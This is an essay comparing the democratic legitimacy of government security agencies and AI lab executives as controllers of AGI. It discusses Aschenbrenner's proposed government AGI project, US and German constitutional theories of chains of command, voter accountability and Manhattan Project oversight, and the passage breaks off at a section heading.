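# Democratic legitimacy and control of AGI: security agencies under elected leaders compared with AI lab executives

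## The two claims and four tests of legitimacy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A handful of private companies, several of the most prominent American, are trying to build it, and governments increasingly treat what they make as a matter of national security. This has led to a dispute about who should be in charge. In early 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a debate on whether "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* reported that he leaned towards government, but warned of some cynicism about his posts because OpenAI had just signed a defence contract.

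Power today is unequal but fairly spread out. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, describes how AGI could concentrate power in whoever controls it. The builders of the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows and who may alter them, and by default that authority falls to the project's leaders. If the system then speeds up AI research enough to produce something far beyond human ability, those leaders could gain a lead that no other government could check in time. Forethought calls this speculative, and thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far because its home government could watch it and step in.

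*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on the models that labs use internally, describes a slower route, in which companies acquire abilities associated with states, such as intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that go with them. A small instance came in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic decided that its model Mythos was too good at finding security flaws for general release and shared it with selected organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats*, an article in The New Republic, describes one firm's ability to make such a decision alone as troubling.

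### The agencies' claim and the labs' claim

The case for security agencies (the defence department, the intelligence agencies and the bodies that direct them) starts with voters, who elect a president and a Congress. The president nominates a defence secretary and a director of the CIA, the Senate confirms them, and they command everyone below them. Defenders of this chain of delegation argue that each appointment and instruction passes some of the voters' authority down to the official at the end.

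Chief Justice John Roberts set out the constitutional theory behind this chain of accountability in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer regulator, from dismissal by the president. Roberts wrote that only officials whom the president can dismiss "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted by Ballotpedia. The defence secretary and the CIA director already served at the president's pleasure, so the ruling changed little for them, but it states the theory on which their claim rests. In a dissent reported in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of raising the president above "his once coequal branches".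 Her objection applies well beyond trade regulation, because voters also elect Congress, and a chain that runs through the president alone leaves Congress out.

Lab executives, meaning the founders, chief executives and boards of the companies that build the most capable models, hold power on a different basis. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) grounds the legitimacy of enterprises in market competition, contractual trust and accountability to shareholders. Executives can also claim indirect consent from voters, because elected legislators wrote the statutes under which companies are founded and can change them at any time. Investors risk their own money and choose directors, staff can resign, and customers can go elsewhere. Because a company is outside the state, it can also refuse the state's demands more easily than an agency under presidential command can.

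Critics answer that this permission confers less legitimacy than it seems to. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that American voters were "powerless against owners" despite universal suffrage. That is too sweeping, since legislatures have broken up monopolies and closed banks. A narrower objection is stronger. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), careful procedure inside a company can make its decisions less arbitrary but "cannot, by itself, supply authorization". Legislators who wrote the law of incorporation allowed people to run businesses, but they did not consider whether a business might come to hold power on the scale of a state.

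### What legitimacy is

Legitimacy is the right to hold and use power over others. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief that a regime is entitled to their obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes his descriptive sense from the normative one, which concerns justification. A good opinion poll could largely settle whether generals or founders have more legitimacy in Weber's sense, but not in the normative sense, because a usurper may be very popular.

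Good results do not settle whether an institution is legitimate either. The philosopher John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust, and most people accept something like this when they obey a tax law they think is unfair.

Competence causes the most confusion in arguments about AI. Lab executives understand their systems better than senators do, and intelligence officers know more about foreign threats than voters do. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, the philosopher David Estlund called the step from such knowledge to a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If being right were enough, he argued, whether Catholics may govern everyone else would depend only on whether Catholics are correct, and Catholics with enough power would get to decide that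 for themselves. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority unless a wide range of reasonable people could accept their claim to expertise.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "Because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test of general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy. He has a point that a majority's size alone proves nothing. But his answer requires someone who can accurately claim to know best, and specialists disagree about how fast AGI will come, how dangerous it is and what to do about it.

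Trust is also a poor substitute. *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) advises the public to put its effort into law and democratic structures rather than rely on either party's good intentions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded part of this in a January 2026 essay that listed AI companies among the dangers, though he called it "somewhat awkward" to say so in his position (reported in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). If the right to hold AGI rested on the holder's character, it could lapse when a new chief executive or president took over.

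### Consent, procedure and outcomes

Philosophers have looked for the source of this right mainly in consent, fair democratic procedure and good outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys all three.

John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. David Hume replied that almost all actual states began in violence and hardly any waited for consent. The labs have the consent of their customers, employees and investors, who all signed something, but that consent does not cover anyone else. People who lose their jobs or some of their safety to an AGI may never have dealt with the company that built it. The agencies' claim to consent is not much stronger, because most citizens have never agreed to their government except by continuing to live under it, and philosophers dispute whether that counts.

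Theories of democratic procedure support the agencies' claim more than the labs'. Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Philip Pettit argues that citizens escape domination when they share equally in control over the state. A company distributes votes by shareholding, so it meets neither standard. Estlund objects that fairness is not enough, because tossing a coin is also fair, and adds that reasonable people must be able to regard the procedure as better than random at reaching good decisions. Pettit's account also requires equal control over the agencies to continue after election day, which their defenders sometimes overlook.

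Either side can appeal to outcomes. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by whether they add to citizens' happiness. Allen Buchanan calls an entity legitimate if and only if it is morally justified in wielding political power, and his minimum standard of justice includes basic human rights and at least a minimal democracy. He would also deny recognition to new political entities that came about by usurpation, which would count against a company that became a government by accident. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that arguments from total benefit persuade only those who stand to gain.

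In discussing climate change and pandemics, Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether undemocratic rule could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for what must be done is robust, and the democratic process is failing to act. Their question offers the strongest basis for defending undemocratic control of AGI. A lab that claimed to be racing ahead of less careful rivals might appeal to it, and so might an agency that kept its work from Congress. Both would struggle to meet the condition about evidence, because people disagree on what must be done about AGI, and Peter argues that evidence usually does not settle political decisions.

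### The four tests

Four tests turn the procedural idea into questions that anyone can put to a holder of power:

- Authorisation: did the power-holders get their positions under rules that the public, directly or through representatives, made?
- Information: do the public or its representatives know enough to judge what the power-holders are doing?
- Control: can they direct, refuse or stop a decision before it takes effect?
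- Removal: can they dismiss those who decide?

Someone who cares only about outcomes could still use the tests as evidence, because overseers who can see a bad decision coming have some chance of preventing it.

In a city where an elected mayor appoints the police chief with the council's approval, the appointment satisfies the test of authorisation. Budget hearings, arrest figures and public-records requests give the council and the press a fair view of the chief's work. The council can forbid a tactic, such as flying drones over protests, before the next protest. The mayor can dismiss the chief, and voters can vote the mayor out.

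The owner of a private security firm that guards a shopping centre holds her position through her own capital and a state licence. Legislators wrote the licensing rules, which gives her only weak authorisation. Residents know little about her firm. The shopping centre can cancel its contract and the state can revoke her licence, but nobody can vote her out. Hardly anyone minds, because her guards have few powers that ordinary citizens lack and people can shop elsewhere.

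Suppose the firm grows until its guards patrol every street in the city, and do it better than the police did. The owner has the same property, licence and skill as before, but residents now live under a power they never granted and cannot take back. The worry about AI labs is similar. Now suppose the police chief sets up a surveillance unit and tells only the mayor. The chief's appointment is still proper, but the council cannot stop a programme it has never heard of, and voters cannot punish anyone for it. This resembles the worry about security agencies, and it shows why a failure of information tends to lead to failures of control and removal.

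Openness does not make up for missing authorisation. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the candour of the 79-page "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out the values of its model Claude, but points out that publishing a document does not make a company accountable to the people the document governs. Neither side has asked the public whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all, a question raised by Harvard's Ash Center.

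### Whose authorisation?

An American election gives a president no mandate from foreigners, so if a president commanded an AGI, people in Lagos or Seoul would feel the effects without having had any part in choosing the commander. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* raises this problem in its headline, and a South African column, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, asked when the rest of the world had consented to AI. The labs have the same problem. Abiri observes that Claude operates in dozens of countries on values that a team in San Francisco chose.

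Political philosophers have debated a similar problem. Arash Abizadeh argues that borders coerce the foreigners they keep out, that democracies owe a justification to everyone they coerce, and that foreigners should therefore have a say in border policy. By the same reasoning, people abroad would have a claim to a say over an AGI used to coerce them. Those who reject Abizadeh's conclusion hold that a state's authority over its own members is special. Buchanan and Robert Keohane set a lower standard for global institutions, which need not be democratic worldwide but must avoid contributing to grave injustice, have no obviously better alternative and follow their own rules.

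Forethought favours a coalition of democracies, with large benefits for the countries left outside and credible assurances about their sovereignty. It argues partly from numbers: moving from one ruler to a project that represents a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This is a reasonable way to count the range of moral views represented, but it does little to reassure the billions of people left out, who have no vote. On scope, the companies have a modest advantage, because a foreign parliament can regulate or ban a commercial model on its own territory but has no comparable power over an American intelligence agency.

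### Ordinary oversight, and what classification does to it

In the United States, the president oversees security agencies by appointing their heads, giving them orders and dismissing them. Congress oversees the agencies less directly. It passes the statutes that create and limit them, approves their funding each year, calls officials to hearings and can impeach them. The Senate also confirms senior appointments. The armed services and intelligence committees in each chamber do most of the detailed work.

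Classification legally restricts certain government information to cleared people who need it for their work. Officials mark material confidential, secret or top secret according to the harm that disclosure would do. Apart from nuclear secrets, which a statute covers, the rules come mainly from presidential orders, so the executive branch largely decides what its overseers may repeat. Members of Congress need no clearance, but they depend on the agencies for briefings, and a member who learns something alarming in a closed session generally cannot tell voters about it. For the most sensitive covert actions, the law lets the president inform only eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight.

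Governments can also keep information from the public without classifying it. By September 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced AI models before release, with government access for up to 30 days. Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra under it. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

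A company board's role in overseeing the chief executive resembles both the president's role and that of Congress. Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and can dismiss the chief executive and approve budgets and large transactions. Directors usually serve part-time and get most of their information from the management they supervise. Their legal duties are to the company and, ordinarily, its shareholders. Founders can weaken the board's check by keeping shares that carry extra votes. In *Who Will Control AI?*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, Renta (2025) argues that recent changes to state corporate law have strengthened insiders further.

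## The proposal for a government AGI project and its chain-of-command argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for putting AGI under government command in his June 2024 online essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "IV. The Project", he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government AGI project, meaning one in which the state owns or commands AGI development, whoever employs the researchers. He did not think this required literal nationalisation. The defence department might deal with AI companies as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

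Most of his reasons concern competence. He argued that startups could not stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, that competition would push some of them to neglect safety, and that only a government could rally the democracies and keep the technology from hostile states. If he is right, the government might do the job better, but that would not give it the right to do the job, for the reason Estlund gave about experts and bosses. One strand of the chapter does concern the right. Aschenbrenner argued that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful, and that only a government could supply a sane chain of command. In steps, the argument runs:

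1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first.
2. Societies have decided that democratic governments should control the military.
3. The institutions that check governments, such as constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, have withstood hundreds of years of testing.
4. The special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test.
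5. So the government should command superintelligence.

The failed test presumably came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. Aschenbrenner called his reasoning Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-standing institutions over untried designs.

He also insisted that his main claim was descriptive. He expected officials to step in once they understood what AGI was, whatever anyone thought of it, and he wrote that the project was inevitable but not guaranteed to be good. A correct forecast would not make a takeover legitimate, since governments have taken many things they had no right to. The project's legitimacy depends on the five steps.

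Aschenbrenner thought Congress would probably have to take part in a government AGI project, both because of the money and for the sake of checks and balances. In a footnote he recalled that Congress, and even the vice president, had not known about the Manhattan Project. He thought the country should probably not repeat that, and suggested Senate confirmation for key officials. He also complained that hardly anyone had worked out what the checks should be. The following year, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) included a section on the chain of command.

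### How well the steps hold

Democracies keep their strongest weapons under elected governments, and few people would want to change that. A columnist writing in the Indian newspaper DT Next in November 2026 asked readers to imagine the start of the Cold War with the chief executives of Lockheed, Boeing and two other contractors in control of the nuclear arsenal. The columnist points out that the designers of the bombs never had the authority to use them.

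Unlike a bomb, a single AGI model could be both a weapon and a civilian tool, able to plan a cyberattack and give tax advice. Aschenbrenner compared AGI to nuclear technology, which has both military and civilian uses, and expected companies to pursue civilian uses freely once the dangerous period had passed, as Boeing built the 707 airliner on its experience with bombers. But an airliner and a bomber are separate machines, so a government can own one and leave the other alone. Whoever commanded an AGI weapon would also command a tool on which hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties might depend, and no democracy has decided that its military should control such a tool. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for central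 management or state ownership, always in the name of things like safety and security. He may be too quick to treat AGI as one more case, but government control of a weapon that is also a general-purpose tool needs a stronger argument than government control of a weapon alone.

Democratic control of AI also does not require government command. The DT Next column calls for democratic control through law and politics, without a state takeover of the companies. A licensing system with the power to stop a model would be another form of democratic control. Aschenbrenner replied that regulation would be too slow, because the situation would change every week and officials would have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. He may be right, but the same speed would be a problem for Congress, whose committees need time to schedule hearings and read briefings. A programme that moves too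 fast for regulators would probably also move too fast for Congress, leaving only the president to oversee it.

Public institutions have a record going back hundreds of years, and labs have nothing like it. This is the hardest part of the argument to dismiss. However, much of that record depends on people being able to refuse orders. Aschenbrenner noted that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without employees' cooperation, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. The same applies to a president. Generals can check a president by refusing illegal orders, but a government that could fight, spy and administer with AI would need fewer generals, and public institutions have not been tested under those conditions.

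### What has happened since 2024

Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts had come true, gained supporting evidence or were on track. Most of the political ones were unfulfilled. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. The government had not used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, for any such project. It had loosened export controls rather than tightening them. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so his main forecast is still open.

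The government instead took steps that involved much less command. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed commitments at the White House, which Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* dismisses as voluntary and nonbinding. Trump's supporters had also warmed to federal ownership stakes in private companies, though Mike Masnick recalled in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) how often they had called Democrats socialists. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defended such stakes from the left, arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits. A stake can earn money for the public and perhaps bring a vote at shareholders' meetings, but it does not place a company in the chain of command, and officials rather than citizens would cast the vote.

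### Nationalisation from the left

In late 2026 several writers on the American left went further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) started from nearly the same premise as Aschenbrenner, describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He objected that Anthropic was promoting a draft bill under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. When readers mistook his proposal for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) ruled out paying the owners anything in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He called the issue a "sovereignty question" and suggested the Defense Production Act as the legal means.

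Nationalising the AI companies would face legal obstacles. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Defense Production Act lets a president prioritise government orders and direct scarce materials, but Congress let the power to requisition property under the Act lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. A lawful takeover of the AI companies would almost certainly need a statute, which would improve its claim to legitimacy. Nationalisation could also complete a process that worries Ackerman, who described AI as an enterprise "embedding itself within the Security State".

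Robert Reich, who was labour secretary under President Clinton, called for a future Democratic administration to nationalise SpaceX and its satellite internet service, Starlink (Miller, 2026, *'Defund Musk': Former Clinton Cabinet official urges Democrats to target SpaceX founder*). He was responding to October reports that Elon Musk had slowed Starlink connections in Ukraine. Jonathan V. Last, a writer at The Bulwark, argued that even a wise and beneficent trillionaire with outright control of SpaceX would be an unacceptable risk. Twitchy's *The Bulwark* (2026), a hostile article, quotes him at length. Last used "nationalise" as shorthand for a range of measures that included a break-up and strict regulation. His argument applies easily to AGI, and it is better than any complaint about a particular executive's behaviour because it concerns the position itself.

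The same standard applies to presidents, which weakens some of the left's case. Reich expected that defunding Musk would have to wait until after 20 January 2029, when he hoped for "a sane administration", according to AMAC's *Will Elon Musk Be First Target of Democrats’ Revenge Crusade?*, a conservative article that quotes his Guardian column. Aschenbrenner wanted government command regardless of the administration. Reich's caution is understandable, but an argument from the chain of command has to hold for whoever wins the presidency, and anyone who would hand AGI to the next president but not to this one is relying on the person in the office.

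In *Reich's Plan To Nationalize SpaceX*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein pointed out that Musk had spent nearly half a billion dollars on Republican candidates in the midterm elections without preventing a Democratic victory, which suggests that wealth buys less political power than Reich supposes. That is a fair point about elections, but it does not address the worry about Ukraine, where Musk's influence came from owning the network.

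Others on the left wanted public control without a government owner. Peter Dorman, in Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), preferred purpose trusts, which hold an enterprise for a stated purpose instead of for profit, because different trusts could follow different priorities. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, drew on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power corporation created after Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories. He also reported proposals for golden shares, which would let a government veto company decisions when public safety was at stake. The Common Dreams article on public offerings called on Congress to set up licensing and a power to halt dangerous work before AI companies could sell shares to the public. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to rein in the leading labs, pause advanced AI development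 and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Anthropic went ahead with its share sale despite the demand for a delay. Goble's *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty* recounts that protesters tried to block the sale, but the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November. Goble regards this as a kind of public ownership because anyone with a brokerage account can now own a piece. However, a shareholder's influence depends on money, so a person with no savings gets none.

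### The American legal version

American judges have developed the chain-of-command idea in cases about who may dismiss federal officials. The Constitution does not mention dismissal except through impeachment. The Supreme Court's majority has reasoned that voters elect only the president and vice president in the executive branch, so everyone else in it exercises the president's authority and must answer to the president.

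*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board Congress had set up to supervise auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss the commissioners only for cause. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a diffusion of power brings a diffusion of accountability, and the Court struck down one of the two layers of protection. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned a bureau whose single director the president could not dismiss at will. Roberts called the president "the most democratic and politically accountable official in Government" and held that the director had to answer to him. A year later, as Ballotpedia notes, the Court applied the same reasoning to the head of a housing finance agency.

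*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) is the most useful of these cases for AGI because it concerned decisions as well as dismissals. Patent judges appointed by the commerce secretary could cancel valuable patents, and no superior in the executive branch could review their rulings. Roberts wrote that such power gets its legitimacy from a clear chain of command that starts with a president "on whom all the people vote". To fix this, the Court let the director of the patent office, whom the Senate confirms, review the rulings. On this reasoning, a superior must be able to overturn an official's decisions, even if the official was appointed from above.

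The line of cases led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which overruled, by six votes to three, *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected trade commissioners from dismissal. Roberts relied on James Madison, who told the first Congress in 1789 that the lowest officers, the middle grade and the highest should depend on the president, and the president on the community, in what he called "the chain of dependence". Roberts also used Alexander Hamilton's argument that with a single president, the public knows whom to blame. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters replied that the Constitutional Convention never debated removal and that early writers held a much wider range of views than the majority described.

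Hamilton's argument depends on the public knowing that a harmful measure exists. The threat of dismissal may even make that information harder to get. ABA Journal describes the firing of the two trade commissioners as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists. An official who can lose her job for displeasing the president has a reason to hide bad news about an AGI programme. An official with a protected post may also hide bad news, and nobody could then dismiss her, which supports the ruling's defenders. But a president will dismiss an official only for conduct that he discovers and objects to.

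The president's power to dismiss officials below the heads of the security agencies is less clear. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not decide whether a president may directly dismiss inferior officers, who work under another presidential appointee. The director of an AGI programme might be one. If the project took the form that Aschenbrenner expected, with companies under contract, the people running the system might not be government officers. The department could cancel the contract, but it would not have the authority over a company's chief scientist that it has over a military officer.

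Congress keeps several powers after the ruling. It can refuse to confirm nominees, reorganise or abolish agencies, and require procedures before they act. Taking back a power it has delegated is harder. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that a president would probably veto the attempt, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A president could then keep control of an AGI programme with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. Annual funding is easier to stop because it runs out unless Congress renews it, so opponents of the programme need only withhold their votes.

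### The German chain of legitimation

German constitutional law has a more demanding theory of what must pass along the chain of command. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, provides that all state authority comes from the people. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a legal scholar who sat on the Federal Constitutional Court from 1983 to 1996, took this to require an unbroken chain of legitimation from the people to every body and official that exercises state power.

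The chain has a personal strand and a substantive strand. In the personal strand, voters elect parliament, parliament elects the chancellor, the chancellor chooses ministers, and ministers appoint officials. The substantive strand ties the content of decisions to the people's will through statutes that bind officials, instructions from ministers, and ministers' duty to answer to parliament. Strength in one strand can partly make up for weakness in the other, but together they must provide a sufficient level of legitimation.

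The court applied the theory in three well-known sets of rulings:

- In October 1990 it struck down laws in Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg that gave resident foreigners a vote in local elections, because the chain had to begin with the German people.
- In May 1995 it struck down parts of a Schleswig-Holstein law that gave public employees' representatives a say in official decisions. The court held that the effectiveness of legitimation mattered more than its form, and that the more a decision affected the performance of public duties, the more firmly the final word had to rest with someone who answered to parliament.
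- In December 2002 it accepted two self-governing water associations whose decision-makers did not all have an unbroken personal chain. It required that parliament define the associations' tasks and powers sufficiently by statute, and that properly appointed officials supervise them.

Brun-Otto Bryde, a legal scholar who later joined the court, criticised the theory for starting from a collective "people" rather than the individuals whom power affects. His objection is especially strong for AGI, because its effects would cross borders.

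An AGI programme would need about as high a level of legitimation as any state activity. The 1995 ruling implies that an accountable official must have the last word on its important decisions. The theory also reveals a weakness in a project that a president starts by order under broad existing powers. The manager would be properly appointed, but no legislature would have decided the programme's purpose or limits, so nearly all its legitimacy would come through the personal strand. The American removal cases concentrate on that strand, although Arthrex comes close to addressing the other.

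The court's reasoning about the water associations might also apply to AI labs. If parliament or Congress defined a company's tasks in detail and accountable officials supervised it, it might matter less that its leaders are unelected. But the court had in mind bodies through which the people concerned manage their own affairs, and AI labs don't give the people they affect a seat in their governance.

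### From a voter to the programme's manager

Suppose that the Department of Defense runs an American AGI project and that one manager controls the training of the system and its use. Five links connect a voter to her:

| Link | What passes down | What must come back up |
|---|---|---|
| Voters to president | The office, for four years | What the programme is for, what it costs and what has gone wrong |
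| President to defence secretary | Appointment with the Senate's consent, orders, the threat of dismissal | Options, risks and disagreements inside the department |
| Defence secretary to under secretary for research | A share of the secretary's powers and budget | Progress, and any request to go beyond the orders |
| Under secretary to programme director | The programme's goals, limits and staff | Test results, security breaches and near misses |
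| Programme director to manager | Instructions on what to train, whom the system obeys and when to switch it off | Records of what the system did and who gave it instructions |

Authority passes easily down this chain through letters of appointment and written orders, but information is harder to send back up, because each official shortens what she receives and has some interest in how it looks. The most important fact about the programme is who can change the instructions the system follows. The manager knows this from the start, but the defence secretary may see only a line about it in a briefing, and voters are not told at all if the programme is classified.

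Small losses of control at each link can compound into a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each link keeps 90% of control, meaning that in nine matters out of ten a subordinate does what the person above would have wanted. Suppose also that failures at different links are independent and never cancel out. Five links together then keep 0.9⁵, or about 59%, although each one looks reliable alone. If a contractor stands between the programme director and the manager, six links keep 53%. If instead there are five links, and the one between voters and president keeps only half while the other four keep 90% each, the total drops to 33%.

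Checks alongside the chain of command can raise the overall success rate above 59%. If Senate hearings kept out unsuitable nominees and so raised the link between the president and the defence secretary from 90% to 95%, the success rate across the five links would rise only to 62%. If congressional committees used their control of the budget to notice and reverse half of the 41 failures in every hundred, the overall rate would rise to nearly 80%. This improvement is large because the committees answer to voters through separate elections and do not depend on the president's orders.

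Because of secrecy, however, the committees may know only what the programme's own officials report, and so may not be an independent check. Failures that the manager hides from her director would then stay hidden from Congress too. The committees might catch one failure in ten instead of half, which would bring the total to about 63%. Nobody can measure control in percentages like these, and subordinates sometimes depart from instructions for good reasons, but the comparison shows why Aschenbrenner should have discussed Congress in more than a footnote.

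### What one vote can settle

Everything in the chain depends on the link at the top, where each voter has one vote to cover every issue. The political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski gave his name to a paradox about this. Suppose that two candidates, Adams and Brown, disagree about taxes, immigration and a government AGI project, and that all voters choose the candidate with whom they agree on more of the three:

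| Share of voters | Taxes | Immigration | AGI project | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Adams | Adams | Brown | Adams |
| 20% | Adams | Brown | Adams | Adams |
| 20% | Brown | Adams | Adams | Adams |
| 40% | Brown | Brown | Brown | Brown |

Suppose Adams beats Brown by 60% to 40%, even though 60% of voters prefer Brown's position on taxes, 60% on immigration and 60% on AGI. The example is contrived, but election results often don't show what voters want on a particular issue. A president elected because of prices or immigration would hold full authority over AGI, and nobody could say what voters wanted done with it. The 2026 midterm elections don't show voters' wishes on AI any more clearly.

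Defenders of elections often answer that voters don't need to choose policies, only to judge results and throw out leaders who do badly. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels attacked this view in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argued that most people adopt the positions of the party or group they identify with, that voters judge the economy mainly by the months just before an election, and that they punish leaders for things no leader controls. In their most famous example, they estimated that President Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties after a series of shark attacks in the summer of 1916. They also estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

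Other political scientists have challenged both the evidence and the inference. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall, in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), examined fatal shark attacks and presidential elections from 1872 onwards. They found little evidence of an effect, and the New Jersey result weakened under other reasonable comparisons. Achen and Bartels defended their reading of 1916 in reply. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves, in *Make It Rain?* (2011), found that voters punish presidents who turn down a governor's request for disaster aid, which is a response to a decision rather than to the weather. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg, in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018), showed that even fully rational voters might change their votes after a disaster, because a flood reveals how well officials had prepared for it.

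The shark story is therefore weak support for a pessimistic view of voters, though the evidence about party loyalty and short memories does not depend on it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's finding in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) matters more for AGI. They found that voters reward presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Most of the work of running an AGI project safely would be preparedness, and a president who delayed a dangerous system for three months would have no visible result to show voters.

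Judging leaders by results also requires that voters see the results, trace them to someone and get another chance to vote. An AGI project could fail to meet all three conditions, because its mistakes might be classified, its effects might be hard to tell apart from those of commercial AI, and its worst effects might be permanent. A second-term president never faces the voters again, and the Senate has never convicted an impeached president. A president may also have interests of his own. The DT Next column cites a Washington Post report that Trump's holding in the chipmaker Nvidia had grown to between $13 million and $62 million in 2026.

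Voters' poor judgement of presidents does not give lab executives a better claim, because voters do not judge executives at all. Aschenbrenner's argument formally meets the tests of authorisation and removal. Officials in a government project would hold their posts under public rules, and each would have a superior who could dismiss them or have them dismissed, up to a president whom voters can replace. For information and control, the argument relies on honest reporting up the chain and on a Congress that knows enough, early enough, to refuse. A chain of appointments guarantees neither. The Manhattan Project, which he uses as his model, had an intact chain of appointments, yet most of Congress did not know the project existed.

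## The Manhattan Project and the civilian atomic commission that followed

The Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's model, was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Army took it over in 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and by early 1945 it employed about 120,000 people. Memoranda and diaries that are now public show which elected officials knew about the bomb, when they found out and what they could have done about it.

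President Franklin Roosevelt approved the first uranium research in October 1939. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a weapon. Two years later he assigned broad policy decisions to a group of five. OSTI, the department's technical information office, lists them as Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Aschenbrenner's footnote about the vice president therefore needs correcting, because Wallace knew about the bomb and his successor, Harry Truman, did not. In September 1942 a smaller Military Policy Committee took charge of making the bomb and planning its use, according to a wartime report in the National Security Archive. Its members were Bush,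 an admiral and two generals, including Groves, and none of them held elected office.

### Disguised appropriations

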